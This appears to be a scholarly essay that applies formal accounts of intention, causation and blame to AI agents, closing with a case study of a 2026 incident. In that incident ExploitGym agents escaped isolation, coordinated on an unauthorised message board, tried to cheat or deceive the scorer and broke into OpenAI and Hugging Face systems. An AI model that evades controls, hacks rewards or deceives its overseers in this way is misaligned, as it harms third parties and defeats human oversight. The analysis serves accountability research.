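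$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\right]$$

The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the contexts *W*, the variables *Y* kept the values that π gives them. The outcome must be in *Y*, the context must be in *W*, and *Y* and *W* must both be as small as possible. All the expectations come from the agent's own model of the world.

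This definition implies that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. A footnote in Carey's thesis describes this theorem as an equivalence, but the implication holds in only one direction. For example, Bob's fire destroyed Alice's car, and he knew that it would, but he didn't intend it to.

Carey calls this kind of intention "additive" because its definition adds an effect that the alternative policy lacks. He also proposes a "subtractive" kind, whose definition removes an effect from the agent's own policy. An agent has subtractive intent to influence a variable if its policy would do no better than the alternative without its influence on that variable.

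### Why an incentive is not an intention

The recommender with the instrumental control incentive on opinion turns out not to intend to influence opinion, at least in the model used so far. It gets 0.5 clicks per user from political posts and 0.1 from ordinary ones. The three tests compare these figures with different imagined situations:

| Test | Imagined situation | Clicks per user | Figure required | Passed? |
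|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control incentive | Political posts, opinions as ordinary posts would leave them | 0.2 | Anything except 0.5 | Yes |
| Additive intent | Ordinary posts, opinions as political posts would leave them | 0.1 | At least 0.5 | No |
| Subtractive intent | Political posts, opinions as ordinary posts would leave them | 0.2 | At most 0.1 | No |

Hardened users are no more likely than other users to click on ordinary posts, so guaranteeing hardened opinions would not make the recommender switch to ordinary posts. If the recommender lost its influence on opinion, political posts would still get twice as many clicks as ordinary ones. The incentive exists because influencing opinion has some value to the recommender. For subtractive intent, that value must be large enough to determine which post it chooses.

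The recommender has subtractive intent in the population where only 5% of users are hardened anyway. The redesigned reward made it switch to ordinary posts there, and if it lost its influence on opinion, it would lose the same clicks.

The result for additive intent depends on which variables are in the model. Suppose we add the screen variable that made the political post a cause of Fay's click. This variable affects clicks but not opinions. If we guaranteed both a political screen and the hardened opinions, showing an ordinary post would get 0.5 clicks, as many as the recommender gets now. An ordinary post would get only 0.2 clicks if we guaranteed just the screen, and 0.1 if we guaranteed just the opinions, so neither is enough alone. The recommender therefore intends both.

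Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model. In one of their examples, a woman diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, she intended only the hit. If one variable stands for both, she also intended the death. They suggest using the single variable if she can't imagine hitting him without killing him. An investigator can't ask a recommender system what it can imagine, and might have no good reason to prefer one model over the other.

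Incentive and intention also differ in ways that no choice of variables removes. An incentive is a fact about every optimal policy for the objective the analyst wrote down, assuming the world works as the analyst's diagram shows. An agent's intention depends on the policy it actually followed, what it was trying to achieve, and what it believed. Incentive and intention differed for the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin.

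The same graphical test applies to both kinds of intent. If the diagram admits no control incentive on *X*, the agent doesn't intend any value of *X*. Ward and colleagues proved this for additive intent, and Carey proved it for both kinds. But the diagram has to show the influences the agent believes in, which may include one that a designer left out because it isn't real.

### Two cases

An agent can cause an outcome without intending it. Ward and colleagues imagine a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who is certain to die without surgery and has a 30% chance of surviving with it. If the patient dies during the operation, the operation caused this death on the operating table. The robot did not intend the death, because a guarantee that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good as operating. If the operation had worked, the robot would have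 intended the survival. The robot's incentive to control whether the patient survives is the same in both cases, because the incentive applies to the variable and not to either of its values.

The robot isn't responsible for the patient's death under the epistemic condition, because operating lowered the probability of death from 100% to 70%. If the outcome is instead "dying on the operating table", operating raised its probability from zero to 70%, and the robot is responsible, though hardly to blame.

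An agent can intend an outcome without causing it. Suppose a campaign's agent earns 1 point for each voter whose opinion hardens and loses 0.1 points for each message it sends. It believes that voters harden if and only if they get a message, so it expects a net 0.9 points from messaging Ben and 0 otherwise. If his opinion were guaranteed to harden, the agent would send nothing, to avoid losing 0.1 points. So the agent intends to harden his opinion. It sends the message, but a spam filter catches it, and Ben's opinion hardens because of something he hears at work.

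The message caused nothing, so the agent isn't responsible for Ben's opinion. The agent may still deserve criticism for trying. Beckers says much the same about an assassin whose bullet misses because another assassin has already brought the victim down.

The definition by Ward and colleagues also has an awkward consequence in this case. If the agent had known that the filter catches 5% of messages, it would not have intended the outcome in the contexts where its message is caught, because the message makes no difference there. This was one of those contexts. It seems odd that knowing more about spam filters should remove the agent's intention. Under the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which averages over contexts, the agent still intended to harden Ben's opinion, so their definition is better for failed attempts.

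### Testing for intention from behaviour

Investigators seldom know what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test of intention. Investigators guarantee the outcome in the agent's environment and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent would act optimally after every such change to its environment and only changes its behaviour when it gains by doing so.

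They apply it to the CoinRun experiments. The agent trained on standard levels kept heading for the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at yellow fruit. When the user's opening message already contained the word, GPT-4 stopped hinting. When the message contained "apple" instead, it kept hinting, which shows that not just any mention of fruit would have stopped the hints.

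Another of their tests is less convincing. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin, and its answer is to call for emergency help. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, its answer is to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get help. But the added information also changes the right advice, so a system that only matched good answers to questions would change its answer too.

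They also report a case where their test fails. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The replies don't show which explanation is right.

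An investigator who can rerun an agent from its log can apply this test to an incident by guaranteeing the outcome just before the action. The test gives better evidence of intention than an incentive analysis because it uses the agent that acted. But it needs a comparison like the apple, in which the investigator guarantees something irrelevant.

### What the developer could foresee

A recommender that predicts clicks without representing opinions has no beliefs about whether anyone's opinion will harden, so it can't meet the epistemic condition. Its developer may well have such beliefs. This suggests that an incentive result obtained before deployment matters more to the developer's responsibility than to the system's.

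Legal questions of responsibility concern people and companies in any case. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which is about lawyers who file documents with invented citations, treats the AI as a tool with no legal agency and the lawyer who signs as responsible. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards for assigning responsibility. The first applies only if a person actually knew the facts, and the second, based on negligence, requires people to avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences.

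Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how the negligence standard fits into a formal definition. A doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor honestly believed the drug was safe, but he had received literature warning of this danger and hadn't read it. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had rather than those he had. A developer who files away an incentive analysis without reading it is in a similar position.

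According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American product liability law already allows a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew or could foresee, and expects a professional developer to take the care of a prudent expert. The paper compares developers with a tugboat operator who had failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger, and suggests that a developer who ignores warning signs is in a weaker position than the operator was.

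But an incentive result helps only if it changes the probability of the harm. Suppose a developer chose to reward the recommender for actual clicks when the redesigned reward was available. In the original population, 50% of users end up hardened under either reward, so choosing the original reward was not a but-for cause of Ana's hardened opinion and did not make it more likely. In the population where only 5% are hardened anyway, 35% end up hardened with the original reward and 5% with the redesigned one. The choice of reward is then a but-for cause of Ana's hardened opinion, and a developer who understood the analysis could have foreseen the difference.

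The developer in the original population isn't cleared of responsibility, because showing only ordinary posts would have left 20% of users hardened instead of 50%. She could have learned this from an experiment on the effects of posts, whether or not the recommender had any incentive. Side effects can be entirely foreseeable, as the loss of Alice's car was to Bob. Some foreseeable harms don't involve the system's objective. For example, Kacianka and colleagues recount that before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its developers had switched off its collision avoidance because that feature interfered with the computer's control of the car.

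The developer's foresight also doesn't excuse the system. If a language-model agent writes in its plan that it will make a user angry to keep her online, the plan is evidence about what the agent believed and intended. Both the agent and its developer could then meet Beckers's conditions.

### Liability for agents that are hard to predict

Recent legal work disagrees about how much developers can foresee. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law can handle AI as long as either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms, and AI agents put both conditions in doubt at once. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also predicts that negligence will be difficult to prove, because agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. It adds that a developer might blame a user who had jailbroken the model (got round its safeguards), but would have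 to prove the jailbreak and perhaps that the safeguards were sufficient.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the American law of agency, under which an employer or other principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule could apply to those who design and deploy AI agents. But the existing rule covers only foreseeable harms, and according to the paper, that limit may not suit systems that behave so unpredictably.

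*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that a failure that can be calculated from a system's architecture and input is a foreseeable engineering risk, not an accident. It cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims about algorithmic design. The court has not found anyone liable on those claims.

An incentive analysis partly supports this second view. It can predict that an optimal recommender will keep choosing posts that harden some users, though not which post will harden which user. A developer who has that prediction can't easily say that the pattern was a surprise.

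Foreseeability may not be the only route to liability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, mentions a proposal to make companies give up profits that their AI products earned unjustly at others' expense. A control incentive is more relevant to this proposal, because it measures what the agent would lose without its influence. A court would still have to decide that influencing people in this way was unjust.

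### Whether "admits an incentive" is a warning

A developer could object that a finding from the graph alone is too weak to put anybody on notice. A diagram admits a control incentive on every variable on a directed path from the decision to a utility, and a useful agent nearly always achieves its goals through such variables. The coffee robot's diagram admits incentives on the beans, the espresso machine and the off-switch, and one invented model is enough to prove each possible. If this counted as a warning, almost every product would have one, and developers who ignored a real danger would look no worse than the rest.

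I think this objection is right about what the graph can prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports a definition of negligence, which it calls debated, that compares the expected benefit of an activity with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A path in a diagram does not give the expected benefit, the probability of harm or its size.

Courts face the same problem when they decide how generally to describe the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that courts should treat alignment failures as foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could foresee the particular failure. It accepts that this helps to establish that a developer owed some duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the fault between several parties. Saying that a diagram admits an incentive is a little more specific than saying that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, because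 it at least names a variable.

Naming a variable matters because the developer can then measure it. If the diagram has a path through users' opinions, a survey of users who saw randomly assigned posts would show how much political posts raise the rate of hardening. A developer who has those figures knows about the harm. One who saw the path but never ran the survey could be faulted for not using an easy way to find out. The case against her is much stronger for a variable like opinions, where influence would obviously be harmful, than for the supply of coffee beans.

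A company might decide it is safer not to draw the diagram, since its lawyers may have to hand it over. The standard that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply to the careless doctor reduces that temptation somewhat, if a competent developer would have done the analysis. It is still unclear whether courts will come to expect competent developers to analyze incentives.

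## Responsibility when many agents contribute to one outcome

Agents with the same objective, information and options have the same incentives, but they can cause different things. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies, but only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death.

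Suppose each marksman earns a bonus of 1 if the prisoner dies. If a marksman fired but the prisoner's fate stayed as it would have been had he not fired, his expected bonus would drop from 1 to 0.9. All ten therefore have the same instrumental control incentive on the prisoner's death, although nine of their shots had no effect on it.

Everyone on the winning side of a vote may contribute to the result without any one of them making the difference. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Each voter had a reason to turn up, since the result might have been close. But B would still have won if any one of them had stayed home, so no single vote is a but-for cause of his victory.

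### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern measure how close an event came to making the difference. Its degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. They use the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows such hypothetical changes.

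In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If B had won by 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters would have had degree 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, rather than 1, so a court could not use them as they stand to divide damages.

Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change. The backup email never went to Carla, so we can hold it unsent, and the post in her feed has degree of responsibility 1. If the post and the email had reached her together, and either alone would have been enough to harden her opinion, each would have had degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw degree 1 if we may suppose that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses the bottle, and 1/2 if we reject that supposition as unreasonable.

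A degree of responsibility assumes that we know the equations and the context. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for an agent that was uncertain about them. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one. When only one of ten marksmen has a loaded rifle, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10 if he thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one.

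In another of their examples, Suzy thinks four situations equally likely:

- The bottle is already broken (degree 0).
- Her rock and Billy's will hit it together (1/2).
- Hers will hit it first (1).
- Billy won't throw (1).

Her blame for the shattering is the average, 5/8. (This uses the more permissive answer for the case where her rock hits first.)

An agent can have responsibility 1 and blame 0 for the same outcome, as when a marksman fires a live bullet that he was certain was a blank. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have considered three sets of beliefs relevant: those the agent had before acting, those it should have had, and those it had afterwards. By design, neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or for what else it could have done.

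Blame resembles an incentive more than responsibility does, because both blame and incentives are averages over possible contexts. The marksman's blame of 1/10 equals the 0.1 of his expected bonus that depends on his shot. But blame uses the agent's own probabilities, while an incentive analysis uses the analyst's. An incentive analysis also compares outcomes with and without the agent's influence, while blame includes partial responsibility in contexts like the 11–0 vote, where the agent contributes to the outcome but couldn't have changed it alone.

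### Agents that react to one another

Unlike voters in a secret ballot, who don't see how others have voted, AI agents that work together usually react to each other, so changing one agent's action can change what the others do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies models in which several agents act over a series of steps, each with only a partial view of the situation. An agent's "information state" is whatever it bases its next choice on. The paper turns these models into structural causal models to work out counterfactuals, and its experiments use the Gumbel-max method for the random choices.

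In one example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin has two chances to poison Victim's water. His policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time and leaves it alone the second, and Victim dies. The first act is not a but-for cause of the death, because without it he would have used his second chance. The pair of actions, poisoning the water and then not poisoning it, passes the but-for test. But it seems odd to call not poisoning the water part of the cause of a poisoning, so they allow an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the counterfactual scenario.

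The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the right answer in that case, but they give another example against it. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's water. Assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and Victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, Victim lives, so the definition counts Bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But Assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so Bodyguard could not have saved Victim.

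A normality ranking doesn't solve this problem. It would be abnormal for Assassin to poison a drink that contains the antidote, so the ranking can exclude the situations in which Victim survives, and then nobody's action counts as a cause, not even Assassin's. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead require that no smaller selection from the cause and the actions held fixed would be enough. Assassin's poisoning is enough by itself, which rules out Bodyguard's choice as a cause.

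Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. The actions in this set for which the agent's information would have been the same are the cause, and the rest are conditions under which they are a cause.

This definition gives the usual judgement about both "Backup" and the railway switch, although the two can have the same equations. It lets us hold only agents' actions fixed. Trainee's shot is a cause when we hold fixed that Supervisor does not shoot. The flip is not a cause of the train's arrival, because the track a train takes is not an agent's action and so can't be held fixed. For Carla, the answer depends on whether we count the email program as an agent.

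Triantafyllou and colleagues also adapt the degree of responsibility to agents with several actions. The version they start from divides the number of the agent's own actions in a cause by the number of all actions in the cause and its conditions, and uses the highest result if there are several causes. An assassin who would have tried only once scores 1, while one who would have tried again scores only 1/2, even though he was more determined. They remove this difference by leaving the agent's own actions out of the conditions before dividing. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting a cause that includes none of the agent's actions as zero, so taking part in more of the causes tends to raise an agent's degree.

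They tested these ideas on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents with fixed strategies played two opponents who chose partly at random. The tests covered 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards.

With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In most of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the agent would have had different information, and the but-for test counted at least three such actions. Most games had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, of which at least four typically failed the requirement about smaller selections. The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting for such problems ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method.

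Triantafyllou and colleagues measured errors against their own requirements, so these figures show that the definitions often disagree, but not that the older ones are wrong. They also knew every policy and background factor and found the causes by exhaustive search, which nobody could do for hundreds of language-model agents.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent must use a specified weakness to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

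METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, with the same kind of task and scoring. One incentive diagram could therefore represent nearly all of them, but their contexts differed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR explains that an agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led agents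 to the board.

### The diagram and the agents' beliefs

A very simple diagram of one agent's situation might look like this (it is only an illustration and does not come from either report):

joining the attack → answer keys → score

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the answer keys, which fits an early public account of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets so they could pass the test. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

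METR reads the records differently. It concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the flags for their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had captured the flag by the intended method. To represent this motive, we have to add another path:

joining the attack → knowledge of the scorer → score

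The larger diagram admits both incentives, and we can't tell from it which of them led any agent to join.

The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so an agent that had worked out the flag could have passed by submitting it. Its score did not depend on anything it might learn from Hugging Face. In a correct model of the test, it had no control incentive on the answer keys or on its knowledge of the scorer, and it had an incentive only in the model it believed. An analyst with access to the scoring code could have correctly calculated that these agents had nothing to gain from the attack, but would have been wrong to predict from this that they would not take part.

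Training may also explain behaviour that gained the agents nothing in this test. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded these behaviours. Like the CoinRun agent, these agents may have learned to pursue something that was associated with reward during training.

### What the logs show

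METR used AI models to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
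| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table's figures of 97 and 89 are so close that they do little to settle the disagreement between METR and OpenAI. The flags are better evidence because they work rather like the behavioural test of intention. Many agents attacked even though they could already obtain the flag, so a lack of correct answers was probably not their main reason for attacking.

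METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning and cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts are good evidence of who posted what and who joined, but weaker evidence of motive, partly because METR had to rely on AI models for most of the reading, and the models made a number of mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts also contain faked entries, left by agents that were learning how to deceive the scorer. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

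An agent's prominence in the logs doesn't establish that it caused the outcome either. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing for causes

A causal test requires us to choose an outcome. Ours is that agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems at all between 11 and 13 July. The table applies the but-for test to several earlier events.

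| Event | But-for cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One typical agent joined the attack | Very unlikely | About 700 agents took part. |
| One agent started the main message board | Doubtful | Agents had started another board about five hours earlier. |
| One agent found the first way in | Unclear | Another agent found a different weakness the same day. |
| OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | Yes | The attack came from runs that it launched afterwards. |
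| OpenAI ran the agents without its production safeguards | Probably | The safeguards would have flagged or blocked many of the actions. |

The agent that found the first way in had also found working login credentials the day before. After it confirmed the discovery, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. To decide whether this agent was a but-for cause, we would need to know whether another agent would have got in without reading its posts.

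In principle, an investigator could restore all the runs, remove those posts and let the agents continue, repeating this many times. METR could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An investigator can't determine from the logs alone what the other agents would have done without those posts.

For the typical agent, a degree of responsibility looks more useful than the but-for test. Suppose that any 10 of the 700 agents would have been enough for the attack. (The figure of 10 is invented, and the real agents were not interchangeable.) Then 690 others would have to drop out before one agent's participation mattered, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/691. An agent that knew how many others had joined would also have very little blame on this measure, even if it knew that the attack was wrong. According to METR, the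 agents did recognise that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

However, these agents were mostly copies. If we treat all 700 as a single agent with 700 actions, the method that Triantafyllou and colleagues start from gives that agent a degree of 691/691, or 1. Whether we count copies or models therefore matters far more here than which definition of causation we use. Counting copies makes sense for deciding which run to examine, but counting models is better for deciding what the developer should change, because retraining a model changes all its copies.

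After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment that bears on the last row of the table. It measured how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. If the same had been true of the agents in the incident, the lower bound on the probability of necessity would be above 0.99 (1 − 1/100), meaning that an agent that broke in would almost certainly not have done so with the production set-up. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the figure may not apply to agents that can recruit one another.

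### The decisions that people made

In the invented example, the attack would still happen if any one of 690 agents dropped out. But if any one working safeguard would have stopped an attack, each safeguard's failure is a but-for cause of it, with a degree of responsibility of 1. So the people who ran the tests may have higher degrees of responsibility than any single agent.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used, switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, and restarted its cyber tests three days later.

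Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that carried it out came from new runs and the old messages were gone. Restarting the tests was a but-for cause, and so was the decision to test the models at all. The but-for test can't show which of these decisions was a mistake.

A degree of blame depends on what the decision-makers believed when they restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. But around 26 May, another team had noticed an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. The leaders' degree of blame is higher if we think they should have known what that team had seen than if we go only by what they knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar choice about a doctor who should have checked his patient's blood pressure, and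 they leave it for the lawyers to argue in court.
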